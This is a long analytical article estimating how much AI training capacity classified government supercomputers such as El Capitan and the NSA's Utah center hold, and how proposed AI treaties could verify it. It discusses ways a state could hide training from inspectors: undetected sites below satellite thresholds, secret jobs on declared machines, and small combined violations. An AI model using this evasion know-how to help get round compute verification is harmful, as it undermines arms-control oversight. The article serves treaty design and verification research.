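# Classified government supercomputers as undeclared AI training capacity

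## What classified computing is and why an AI treaty would have to count it

Classified computing is the use of computers to process information that a government keeps secret by law. The machines range from a few servers on a military base to some of the largest supercomputers in the world. They are kept in secure sites, which are government or contractor facilities that only people with security clearances may enter. The United States requires its most sensitive intelligence to be handled in a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF), a room or building that officials have accredited for the purpose. The networks inside secure sites are often air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to the internet or any less secure network, so outsiders cannot watch what runs on them.

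Some of these machines use the same kinds of chips that companies use to train AI models. Since 2023, researchers have drafted several international agreements that would limit AI training. If a state with such machines signed one, foreign inspectors could not easily get access to those computers.

### Who runs these machines, and for what

Nuclear-weapons laboratories have the best-documented need for classified computing. The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992 and in 1995 began the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which uses experiments and simulation to judge whether aging warheads would still work. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the weapons laboratories for the Energy Department, traces its supercomputers to that change (NNSA 2024). Its newest, El Capitan, is at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California and also serves the Los Alamos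 and Sandia laboratories. According to Livermore's annual report, the machine is used for three-dimensional simulation of weapon performance, support for certifying warheads, fusion research, and nonproliferation and counterterrorism (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory 2026).

Signals-intelligence agencies intercept other countries' communications and try to read them. In the United States, this is the job of the National Security Agency (NSA). NSA's *Mission & Combat Support* describes the job as cryptology, which covers both foreign intelligence and the protection of the government's own systems. Breaking a cipher can require enormous numbers of repeated calculations. Sorting intercepts is more like search and translation, and the agency already works with AI in this area. NSA's *Research Overview* lists language technology, computer vision, the analysis of very large graphs, and the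 teaming of people with AI agents.

Armed forces also run classified networks, and much of what runs on them comes from private firms. In May 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the War Department, announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, to put their AI on its Impact Level 6 and 7 networks, which carry classified data. Contractors therefore belong on the list of operators, and counting only government-owned computers would miss some of the capacity.

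### Training compute and the chips that supply it

A current AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. To train it, a computer runs data through the model, measures the error in the output, and shifts every number slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this a huge number of times. Each step consists of multiplications and additions. Training compute is the total number of these operations in a training run, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). FLOP/s is a machine's speed, the number of operations it performs each second.

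AI accelerators are chips that perform huge numbers of calculations in parallel. A machine's capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips whose combined peak speed would match the machine's. Peak speed depends on numerical precision. Physics simulations generally need double precision, in which each number takes up 64 bits, because small rounding errors build up over a long calculation. AI training can use 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers, which a chip can process much faster. A supercomputer's published speed is normally its double-precision speed, so it is a poor direct measure of how fast the machine could train a model.

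Drafters of agreements settled on compute largely because they had no better option. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would prefer to limit what a trained system can do, but they write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody can confidently predict this before training, so they use compute as a proxy. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds practical reasons. Advanced models require compute, and the amount used to train them had roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Chips are also physical objects that inspectors can count and governments can withhold, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

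### What the proposed agreements would limit

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds numerical thresholds in four, all from 2025: the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the "pause button" proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The other four focus on verification methods and do not set a threshold.

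| Proposal | Training runs banned above | Training runs licensed or monitored above | Limits on a cluster's size or speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for further training of an existing model) | 10²² FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | License above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, ban above 10¹⁹ |
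| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | License above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, ban above 10²⁰ |

The highest training threshold is 100,000 times the lowest. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, if they ran in 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed. On the same assumptions, a state that wanted to finish within six months would need about 64 H100s for 10²⁴ FLOP and about 64,000 for 10²⁷. An H100 peaks at 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so a speed limit of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is equivalent to about 100 H100s and a limit of 10²⁰ to about 100,000, or half as many at 8-bit speed.

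The amount of classified computing a treaty would need to cover thus depends heavily on which proposal is adopted. Only the very largest secret installations could matter under a threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP, but a threshold of 16 H100s would cover almost any serious classified machine, whatever its purpose. Scher and colleagues include "every supercomputer" among their examples of a "covered chip cluster". Within 120 days of their treaty's entry into force, each party would have to declare all such clusters and hand over a register of the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers.

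In this literature, a declaration is a confidential self-report that other parties then check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes declarations of ownership (which large clusters a party has) from declarations of use (what it ran on them). Undeclared compute can therefore be a hidden machine or a hidden job on a known one.

### Why not simply exempt them?

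A government could reasonably object that its weapons codes and intercepts have nothing to do with frontier AI, and that an AI treaty should not make it open them to a rival. Scher and colleagues accept that militaries and intelligence agencies "may not want any monitoring of their datacenters". They would let sensitive sites rely more on automated checks and give foreign inspectors less access, but they would not exempt these sites. They admit that other parties might find even this leniency unfair.

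The case against an exemption rests on a general argument about verification from Baker and colleagues. A state that means to cheat will do so where it is least likely to get caught, so the chance of catching it is roughly the chance at the weakest point. If treaty partners agree not to inspect a class of buildings, that class becomes the weakest point, even if no AI training has ever happened there.

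AI is already present at these sites. When it unveiled El Capitan, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2024) said the machine would support uses including AI assistants "trained on classified data". According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the War Department intends to let companies train copies of their existing models on such data in accredited data centers. The draft by Scher and colleagues would count that as post-training, which it bans starting at 10²³ FLOP. Neither plan implies a secret attempt to build a leading model, but they make it hard to argue that classified computers are outside the scope of an AI treaty.

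### Three kinds of secrecy

Outsiders can be ignorant of a classified computer in quite different ways, and each way defeats a different check.

El Capitan is the clearest example of a known machine with a secret workload. Its size is public. It has some 44,000 graphics processors, and in November 2026 it ranked second on the TOP500 list of the fastest supercomputers, behind China's LineShine (Ma, 2026, *China’s LineShine retains top world supercomputer ranking, leads two global benchmarks*). Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory first used it for open science, including a prize-winning tsunami-warning system, then moved it to classified operations in 2025. Brad Wallin, the laboratory's deputy director for strategic deterrence, said in SIGNAL Media's *The LLNL Recruits Emerging Technologies for Nuclear Missile Modernization* that AI "wasn't actually the driving need" for buying it, but that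 staff were now starting to explore AI with it. Outsiders therefore know the categories of work but not how much machine time each one gets.

El Capitan would easily pass an ownership check, but its use would be harder to verify. Baker and colleagues treat verifying that a declared cluster has no large undeclared jobs as a separate goal. One standard method is to rerun a sample of the declared work and compare results, but El Capitan's declared work is simulating nuclear weapons, and no government will give a rival the code. Monitoring the electricity supply is less intrusive but works badly here. Scher and Thiergart (2025) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that measuring a whole data center's power draw reveals little if the center also runs power-hungry work other than AI. They would keep AI chips apart from other computing, and away from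 sensitive military facilities altogether, but El Capitan does both AI and other computing on a single machine.

The NSA's Utah Data Center, south of Salt Lake City, is in plain view, but its contents are secret. KCUR (2013) reported that the center cost $1.2 billion and had 100,000 square feet of computer floor space in four halls and a 65-megawatt power supply, but that the agency would not say how many servers it holds. An NSA spokeswoman told reporters that the center's data capacity was classified, according to Michigan Public (2013), which also carried an estimate of five zettabytes from William Binney, a former NSA technical director turned whistleblower. Binney thought this was enough to store about a century of the world's communications, with room left for codebreaking. This is one person's estimate, made before the center fully opened, and it covers storage, which is of little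 help in judging how many accelerators are inside.

Verification fails at an earlier step in Utah than at Livermore. Satellites can find the building, but outsiders can't determine the type and number of chips, which the register requires. The electricity supply limits how many chips the site could run, since Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents need about 10 megawatts. It doesn't establish a minimum, because the halls could contain nothing but disks. Baker and colleagues consider declarations of ownership the less sensitive kind, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. This is somewhat reassuring for weapons laboratories, which already publish the speed of their machines, but less so for a codebreaking agency, whose computing capacity could hint at which ciphers it can break. The UN Scientific Advisory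 Board describes the general problem as a tradeoff between transparency and security, most acute where basic facts such as location or capacity would reveal something strategic.

If no outsider knows about a site, neither a register nor an inspection helps, because nobody knows where to send the inspectors. The site has to be detected by national technical means (a state's own satellites and other remote sensors), by tracing chips from factory to owner, or by informants. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly because their cooling equipment is unusually large for the size of the building. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the coolers resemble those on a hospital or a supermarket, and at 100, the whole installation fits into a 12-meter container.

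Those figures assume that nobody is trying to hide computing facilities. If a state is, the same authors say, hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents "cannot be ruled out". They acknowledge that their detection limit rests on a single piece of open research, which intelligence agencies may well be able to improve on. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers the seabed as a hiding place and notes that nobody had seriously investigated whether such sites would be detectable. Chip production gives a cruder bound on hidden capacity. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

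They also judge hidden sites to be the hardest part of the problem and known facilities to be comparatively manageable. This seems right for commercial data centers, but their reasoning assumes that inspectors have continuing physical access to the chips and that someone can switch the facility off as a last resort. They also explicitly leave aside questions of sovereignty. Access, shutdown and sovereignty are the points in dispute at a weapons laboratory or an intelligence agency, so a known machine there may be nearly as hard to verify as a hidden one.

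A state could also combine these kinds of secrecy. Baker and colleagues warn that several violations, each too small to notice, could add up to a large one, for instance if the state used both spare hours on a declared machine and a modest hidden cluster.

A treaty would therefore need to measure how much frontier-relevant compute governments hold, meaning enough connected computing to train a model near the leading commercial ones of the day within about six months. Outsiders can estimate the amount in machines like El Capitan and buildings like the one in Utah from published speeds, power supplies and budgets. For places that nobody outside has found, they can at best set an upper limit on how much more there could be.

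## Converting a supercomputer, a power supply or a budget into AI training capacity

Outsiders can convert a chip count, a power supply or a budget into H100-equivalents (H100e), and then convert H100e into the number of days a given training run would take. A chip count gives a fairly exact answer, but an estimate from power or money can easily be off by a factor of two.

### Why the TOP500 ranking misleads

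The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve a very large system of linear equations in double precision (FP64). China's LineShine took first place in June 2026. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) gives its speed on the test as 2.198 exaflops, or 2.198 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, compared with 1.809 exaflops for El Capitan. But in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, El Capitan's peak speed is about four times LineShine's.

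The order reverses because chips differ in how much they gain from lower precision. The 16-bit peak is about 16 times the official double-precision peak for El Capitan, but only four times for LineShine. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's Matrix, a cluster of 112 Nvidia H100s, has an official double-precision peak of 3.8 petaflops (0.0038 exaflops), or 34 trillion operations per second for each chip. An H100 can reach 990 trillion in 16-bit arithmetic, about 29 times as many.

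Converting double-precision speeds directly into H100s would therefore give badly wrong estimates of AI training capacity. At Matrix's rate, El Capitan's double-precision peak of 2.79 exaflops would equal 82,000 H100s, almost twice what its chips can deliver in AI training. LineShine's 2.7 exaflops would equal 80,000 H100s, about four times even a generous estimate of its capacity.

The list also has gaps, because operators submit their machines voluntarily. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues judged it too incomplete for a reliable analysis of AI computing and built their own dataset. For example, a cluster of 632 H100s at Lincoln Laboratory, a US defense research center run by MIT, ranked 114th in June 2025, according to *Scaling Performance of Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025). By then xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had 200,000 Nvidia chips in a single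 supercomputer, Colossus.

### Converting chips

The usual definition of an H100e comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a database kept by a nonprofit research institute. It compares chips by their peak 8-bit speed, and uses 16-bit speed for chips that have no 8-bit mode:

H100e = number of chips × peak 8-bit speed of one chip ÷ 1,979 trillion operations per second

The divisor is the H100's peak speed, which is the same as that of the later H200. AMD's *Supercharging AI and HPC* gives the H200's peak as 1,978.9 trillion operations per second. This is a "dense" speed. Chipmakers also advertise "sparse" speeds, which are twice as high but apply only when the chip can skip zeros in the data. Nvidia publishes the sparse figures, and AMD halves them before comparing them with its own. Dividing a machine's sparse speed by a dense one doubles its apparent capacity.

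El Capitan contains 44,544 AMD MI300A chips, each combining a graphics processor and ordinary processor cores in one package. (Livermore also lists 11,520 nodes with four chips each, which would make 46,080 chips, but its totals for processor cores and memory match the lower number.) AMD (2025) rates the MI300A at 980.6 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and 1,961.2 trillion in 8-bit, so one MI300A equals 0.99 H100e. The whole machine peaks at 43.7 exaflops in 16-bit and 87.4 in 8-bit, equivalent to about 44,100 H100e.

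H100e measure only arithmetic. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold that year, while its capacity to run AI agents grew almost twice as much. This matters somewhat for training too, because much of the work in reinforcement learning, the later stage of training, consists of running the model. The model makes many attempts at a task and learns from how well they do. If two sites had equal H100e, the one with newer chips would probably finish this stage sooner.

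### Converting megawatts and dollars

Estimates of the power that 100,000 H100s need range from 100 to 150 megawatts (MW). Koopmanschap and Barten put 10,000 H100e at 10 MW, which is equivalent to 100 MW for 100,000. Nvidia rates an H100 at up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, because servers, networks and the building also need electricity, so 100,000 H100s would need about 140 MW. Pilz and colleagues estimate that Colossus needed about 300 MW for its 200,000 chips in March 2025, or 150 MW per 100,000. The average of the three estimates is 130 MW, which is a reasonable figure for chips of the H100's generation.

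Pilz and colleagues found that the leading AI supercomputers improved their performance per watt 1.34-fold each year. The H100 became widespread in 2023, and three more years at that rate would reduce the power requirement to about 54 MW per 100,000 H100e. But the largest known AI data center, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 700,000 H100e and 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity, according to Epoch AI. It therefore has 157 MW per 100,000 H100e, which is slightly worse than Colossus. For a site with unknown chips, 130 MW per 100,000 H100e is a sensible central figure, and dividing the site's power by 54 MW instead gives an upper limit on how many hundred thousand H100e it could hold.

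The central figure of 130 MW per 100,000 H100e is rough, as El Capitan and LineShine show. *El Capitan Systems Getting Started Workshop* (Pankajakshan, Day and colleagues, 2025), a set of slides for the machine's users, puts El Capitan's peak draw at 34.8 MW. At the central figure, that implies 27,000 H100e, about 40% below the true number. Part of the gap probably arises because the 34.8 MW covers the machine but not the building's cooling. LineShine draws about 42 MW, which implies 32,000 H100e, about 60% above the number its processors support.

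Colossus is again the best-documented case for converting a budget into capacity. Its hardware cost about $7 billion, or $35,000 per H100e. This is close to the figure of about $31,000 per chip implied by Scher and colleagues' price for 16 H100s. New Carlisle's capital cost of $35 billion is equivalent to $50,000 per H100e, but presumably includes buildings and electrical equipment. Hardware alone has probably become cheaper. In Pilz and colleagues' data, the cost of leading systems rose 1.9-fold a year and their performance 2.5-fold, so the price of a given amount of computing fell by about a quarter a year. If that continued, hardware would cost around $22,000 per H100e by the end of 2026.

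| Known quantity | Conversion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Chips × peak 8-bit speed ÷ 1,979 trillion per second | 44,544 MI300As: 44,100 H100e |
| Power supply | 130 MW per 100,000 H100e (54 MW for an upper limit in 2026) | 100 MW: 77,000 H100e, at most 185,000 |
| Budget | $35,000 per H100e for hardware at 2025 prices; $50,000 for a complete data center in 2026 | $1 billion: 29,000 or 20,000 H100e |

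A government budget line often pays for staff, software and maintenance as well as hardware, and a power supply may also feed disks or offices. Estimates of AI training capacity based on either one therefore tend to be too high when outsiders don't know how the money or power is divided.

### How long El Capitan would take to train a model

Training time equals the training compute divided by the product of the machine's peak speed and its utilization, the share of peak that a real training run achieves. *Democratizing AI* (2025), which surveys training on large clusters, lists utilization from 28% on 2,048 AMD chips to 52% on 3,072 Nvidia A100s. A mid-range estimate of 35% seems fair for a well-prepared team on AMD hardware.

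This is lower than the 66% of double-precision peak that El Capitan reached on the TOP500 test, but higher than the 0.6% it reached on HPCG, another standard benchmark, which involves more irregular movement of data. AI training falls between the two because it consists mostly of multiplying large blocks of numbers, which suits the chips, but the chips also spend time waiting for data and for one another.

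At 35% of its 16-bit peak, El Capitan would run at 15.3 exaflops, or 1.32 × 10²⁴ operations per day. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take 8 days, one of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 76 days, and one of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 757 days. In six months, El Capitan could perform about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

These times depend on the numerical precision used. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training at half of peak speed, which would let El Capitan finish 10²⁶ FLOP in under four weeks and 10²⁷ in about nine months. Developers use 8-bit arithmetic for only parts of training because some steps need higher precision, and a team new to the hardware would have trouble reaching half of peak speed.

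### How this compares with the leading models

The largest training run known to Epoch AI is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. El Capitan would need 379 days to complete it. Most figures for training compute are outside estimates, because companies rarely disclose them. Epoch AI notes that the developers of several models released too little information for a direct calculation.

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data on the training of its Claude models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). El Capitan could match the training compute of any model below 10²⁶ FLOP in 76 days or less. Kaplan attributes the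 low figure to rapid progress in algorithms and argues that training compute is no longer a sufficient guide to what a model can do.

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called this bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute, since clusters too small to be monitored could soon train dangerous models. The post adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov, another user, replied that "most" does not rule out the strongest Claude models having used more, and that the damage to verification depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. Nesov had earlier put the largest 2026 models at 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, but the reply uses a lower figure, 3 × 10²⁶, for one of Anthropic's biggest models. Both figures are guesses by someone outside the companies. El Capitan would need 984 days for the higher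 amount and 227 for the lower.

El Capitan's compute is therefore frontier-relevant by the standard of a typical leading model of 2026, but not by that of the largest. The choice of standard would have mattered less a year or two earlier, when most observers expected every leading model to need more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

All these figures count only the final training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* argues that OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, even though the final run was smaller. Epoch AI projected that OpenAI's spending on research compute would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A secret program that had to find its own methods would need to run similar experiments, so 76 days on El Capitan would not be enough. A program with access to proven methods could skip most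 of them.

### LineShine, the fastest machine without accelerators

LineShine is at the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen. Its reported uses are scientific, such as climate prediction and drug discovery. Its Chinese-designed general-purpose processor has built-in units for multiplying matrices, the core operation of AI, and the machine has no graphics processors. Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026) presents this design as a way to avoid the delays of moving data between two kinds of chip.

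Dongarra gives LineShine's peak speed as 11 exaflops in 16-bit arithmetic and 40.2 exaops (10¹⁸ operations per second) in 8-bit. By the standard definition, the 8-bit figure equals about 20,300 H100e. This overstates LineShine's training capacity, because its 8-bit mode works on whole numbers, which developers use mainly to run finished models. Training in 8-bit normally relies on a floating-point format that Dongarra does not list for LineShine. On 16-bit speed alone, LineShine is equivalent to about 11,100 H100s, a quarter as many as El Capitan.

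| Training run | Training compute | El Capitan | LineShine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | 8 days | 30 days |
| Upper limit for most 2026 Claude models | 10²⁶ FLOP | 76 days | 301 days |
| Grok 4, the largest known run | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 379 days | 4.1 years |
| Threshold proposed by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 757 days | 8.2 years |

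The table applies 35% utilization to both machines. LineShine's designers report that some AI operations use more than 40% of its matrix units' capacity, so 35% is possible, but a whole training run usually has lower utilization than its most efficient operations. Each processor also has only 32 gigabytes of fast memory, against 128 for an MI300A. Dongarra says LineShine is used to train billion-parameter models that predict the forces between atoms, and Sun Yat-sen University mentions running large AI models on it. Neither describes training a large language model. In six months LineShine could perform roughly 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than the leading models used but well above the lower treaty thresholds.

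### What happened when researchers trained language models on laboratory machines

A scientific supercomputer's peak speed is useful for estimating AI training capacity only if the machine can train language models. Researchers have tested this on several machines, mostly in the US Energy Department's open laboratories.

| Machine | What the researchers trained | Chips used | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
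| Summit, Oak Ridge | RedPajama-INCITE, 3 and 7 billion parameters | Nvidia V100s | Completed models; the old chips and node design caused difficulties |
| Frontier, Oak Ridge | FORGE, a family of scientific language models | Up to 2,048 AMD MI250Xs | 28% of peak speed |
| Aurora, Argonne | Mula, up to 220 billion parameters | 12,288 GPU tiles (6,144 Intel chips) | About 90% scaling efficiency |
| TX-GAIN, Lincoln Laboratory | A model of binary code, 350 million parameters | 256 Nvidia H100s | Trained on the full dataset |

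The Aurora experiment described in *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) is the most encouraging for anyone who wants to train a large model on a government machine. When the number of tiles rose 32-fold, from 384 to 12,288, training ran at about 90% of the speed that perfect scaling would have given. This figure does not measure utilization, since a program can scale almost perfectly and still use a small share of each chip's peak. The model, Mula, is also a "mixture of experts", which uses only part of the model for each piece of text, so its 220 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) need far less computing than the same number in a conventional model.

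The FORGE team used about 5% of Frontier's 37,632 accelerators. *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (2023) describes how another group prepared the machine for models of up to a trillion parameters. The group mostly adapted software written for Nvidia chips and worked out the best way to split a model among thousands of processors.

The Lincoln Laboratory experiment is the closest to classified computing, since the laboratory's computing center serves users at several levels of security. The model is tiny by commercial standards, and the researchers were studying how to scale up training, so the experiment is weak evidence of the hardware's limits.

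Comparable public figures for El Capitan, or for its smaller unclassified sibling Tuolumne, are hard to find. Pankajakshan and colleagues include instructions for speeding up PyTorch and TensorFlow, the standard software for building AI models, so Livermore evidently expects people to train models on these systems. How well a language model of any size would run across all of El Capitan can still only be extrapolated from Frontier, which has an earlier generation of AMD chips and separate graphics and ordinary processors. The largest of the laboratory experiments used 6,144 chips, fewer than El Capitan has. Google has run training jobs on more than 50,000 of its own chips, so training at that scale is feasible on hardware and software designed for it.

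### What would slow a training run down

In the most common method of parallel training, each group of chips processes a different share of the data, and the groups must combine their results before the next step. A slow network leaves the chips idle. On El Capitan, each chip has one link of 200 gigabits per second to the rest of the machine, half the capability AMD lists for the MI300A. This will slow training somewhat, though the experience on Aurora suggests that the slowdown would not be crippling. A state could also spread a run over several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that clusters of around 5,000 chips might carry out a large run together, so smaller classified machines belong in the count as well.

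Memory is less of a problem. The Frontier group calculated that a trillion-parameter model needs 24 terabytes during training. Users of El Capitan can fill about 120 gigabytes per chip, so 200 of its 44,544 chips could hold the model. In practice, a team would use many more to leave room for intermediate results. El Capitan's MI300A chips each have more memory than the 80-gigabyte H100s in Livermore's Matrix cluster.

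Software and stability take more effort. *RedPajama* (2024) reports that Summit's V100 chips did not support the 16-bit format now standard in AI, so the team training the RedPajama-INCITE models there had to use an older format and constantly rescale numbers to keep training stable. Dividing a model across Summit's six-chip nodes was also awkward. El Capitan supports the newer format and has four chips per node, so it would avoid both problems.

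Other supercomputers might need to be converted before they can train large AI models. When Swiss researchers trained the language model Apertus on Alps, the national supercomputer, they had to clear storage bottlenecks and stabilize the network before a long run was practical. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes this as turning a supercomputer into a machine-learning platform. At Livermore, one of the two recommended network settings for AI software has "slows-mpi" in its name. MPI is the messaging system that physics simulations use, so the fastest setup for AI on this machine slows those simulations.

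Scheduling rules would also limit training runs, but a government can order them changed. El Capitan's normal queue limits a job to 24 hours and 4,096 nodes, a little over a third of the machine. At 35% utilization, such a job could perform 4.9 × 10²³ FLOP. A team can save its model at the end of each job and continue in the next, so 10²⁵ FLOP would take 21 consecutive jobs and 10²⁶ would take 206. The laboratory can also reserve the whole machine for one user, an arrangement it calls dedicated application time.

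An AI training run on El Capitan would most disrupt the nuclear-weapons simulations for which the government bought the machine. Its managers allocate time in six-month campaigns of 180 machine-days, shared among the three weapons laboratories. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use 42% of a campaign, and staff in the weapons programs would surely notice. Much smaller runs could fit within existing allocations. Each laboratory receives 24 machine-days per campaign for its own long-running projects, enough for about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is three times the limit proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues and 30 times the one proposed by Scher and colleagues. A laboratory could complete a run of that size without taking any time from the other two.

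## The computers of the US nuclear-weapons laboratories

The El Capitan supercomputer accounts for about 94% of the classified AI training capacity that outsiders can identify at the three US nuclear-weapons laboratories: Lawrence Livermore in California, and Los Alamos and Sandia in New Mexico. The rest is in much smaller machines. Los Alamos expects to receive most of Mission, a second large classified computer, in 2027. The Energy Department is also building far bigger AI systems at laboratories that do open science.

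### Why a country that stopped testing needs exascale computers

The data from US nuclear tests describe warheads as they were in 1992 or earlier. Since then, parts have aged and engineers have replaced or modified others. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Future Generation High Performance Computing Center (FG-HPCC)* (2025), a request for information from computer makers, warns that the stockpile "continues to move further from the nuclear test base". The laboratory expects to need more realistic simulations and "orders of magnitude" more computing to run them. GAO (2026), the audit office of Congress, notes that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) also relies on simulations to develop new designs and materials, which adds to the demand for computing.

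A weapon simulation divides the object into small cells and calculates how the material in each cell changes over a very short time step. Halving the width of the cells in three dimensions produces eight times as many, and the time steps usually have to be half as long too, so the work grows about 16-fold. A code can save computation by treating the weapon as symmetrical, but a flaw on one side breaks the symmetry. Rob Neely, who directs weapon simulation at Livermore, said in Nextgov/FCW's *El Capitan supercomputer is ready to handle nuclear stockpile and AI workflows* that El Capitan would let scientists include manufacturing imperfections, as well as "abnormal and hostile environments" (roughly, accidents and enemy defenses). Los Alamos National Laboratory's largest runs, which it calls "hero" simulations, take months, and the laboratory expects Mission to finish them in days.

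Livermore reports that graphics processors (GPUs) have cut some simulations from weeks to hours, and that the slowest part of large projects is now the human work. It wants to speed up that work with AI and automation, and by about 2030 it hopes to have a computing center with one element for simulation and another for training and running AI models. The laboratories first acquired AI-capable chips largely to simulate weapons, but AI is now becoming a reason to buy them.

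### How El Capitan moved onto the classified network

*El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* (LeGendre and Bertsch, 2025) describes how El Capitan went from open science to classified work. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) delivered the computing hardware between March and May 2024, administrators got access in June, and the first scientists followed on an unclassified network. Livermore formally accepted the machine in October.

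To certify the computer for classified use, staff had to test its reliability, plan support for users at all three laboratories, and demonstrate at least three unclassified codes from the weapons program. One of these, Ares, simulated a fluid instability with 97.5 billion cells. Ares achieved four times the throughput it had on Sierra, Livermore's previous flagship, with half as many nodes. The acceptance tests also included LBANN, a program for training neural networks.

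The switch to the classified network took about two weeks at most. LeGendre and Bertsch chart the machine's unclassified jobs up to March 16, 2025, and report that it moved that month. Under a treaty, inspectors could use the open period before such a switch to count the chips and record their serial numbers, while the machine still held no secret data.

### The machines at Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia

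Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory publishes a list of its computers and the network each one is on. The list includes the computers in its Secure Computing Facility, which are used for classified work. The other two laboratories publish less.

| Machine | Laboratory | AI chips | Status | Power (MW) | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Livermore | 44,544 AMD MI300A | Classified | 34.8 | 44,100 |
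| Venado | Los Alamos | 2,560 Nvidia GH200 | Classified since 2025 | about 3 | 2,600 |
| Tenaya | Livermore | 96 AMD MI250X | Classified | about 0.1 | about 20 |
| Tuolumne | Livermore | 4,608 AMD MI300A | Unclassified | about 3.6 | 4,600 |
| RZAdams | Livermore | 512 AMD MI300A | Unclassified, restricted | about 0.4 | 500 |
| Matrix and RZVector | Livermore | about 176 Nvidia H100 | Unclassified | about 0.2 | 180 |
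| El Dorado | Sandia | about 1,500 AMD MI300A | Unclear | about 1.2 | 1,500 |
| Mission (2027–28) | Los Alamos | 2,160 Nvidia Rubin | Classified | about 10 | 19,100 |
| Vision (2027–28) | Los Alamos | 1,298 Nvidia Rubin | Unclassified | about 6 | 11,500 |
| Veritas (2027–28) | Los Alamos | 576 Nvidia Rubin | Probably unclassified | about 3 | 5,100 |

Only El Capitan's power figure is published. The estimates for the other MI300A machines are scaled down from it by chip count. The estimates for the H100-generation machines are based on 130 MW per 100,000 H100e, and those for the Rubin machines on 54 MW per 100,000 H100e, the more efficient rate projected for 2026.

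El Capitan also has far more capacity than its budget would suggest. It cost $600 million, according to Axios' *Up close with the world's largest supercomputer*. At $35,000 per H100e, that would buy about 17,000 H100e, less than 40% of what the machine has. Government buyers can evidently pay much less than an AI company does for the same computing power, so a secret program's budget may not be a reliable upper limit on its capacity.

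The laboratories also run many clusters without AI accelerators. Livermore's classified Bengal has 1,158 nodes of Intel processors, and the newer Lynx has 952 and will handle some classified work, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lynx supercomputing cluster enters production at Lawrence Livermore* (2026). Los Alamos has the larger Crossroads. Recent Intel server chips have small matrix units that can perform 2,048 8-bit operations per core in each clock cycle. At that rate, Bengal would equal about 270 H100e, and all the classified processor-only clusters together would equal perhaps one or two thousand. Training a large model on them would be awkward, and the totals below exclude them.

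Sandia is the least documented of the three. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025) names a system called Hops, which has been used in AI training, but gives no chip count. Sandia also has El Dorado, a small system related to El Capitan.

### Mission and Vision

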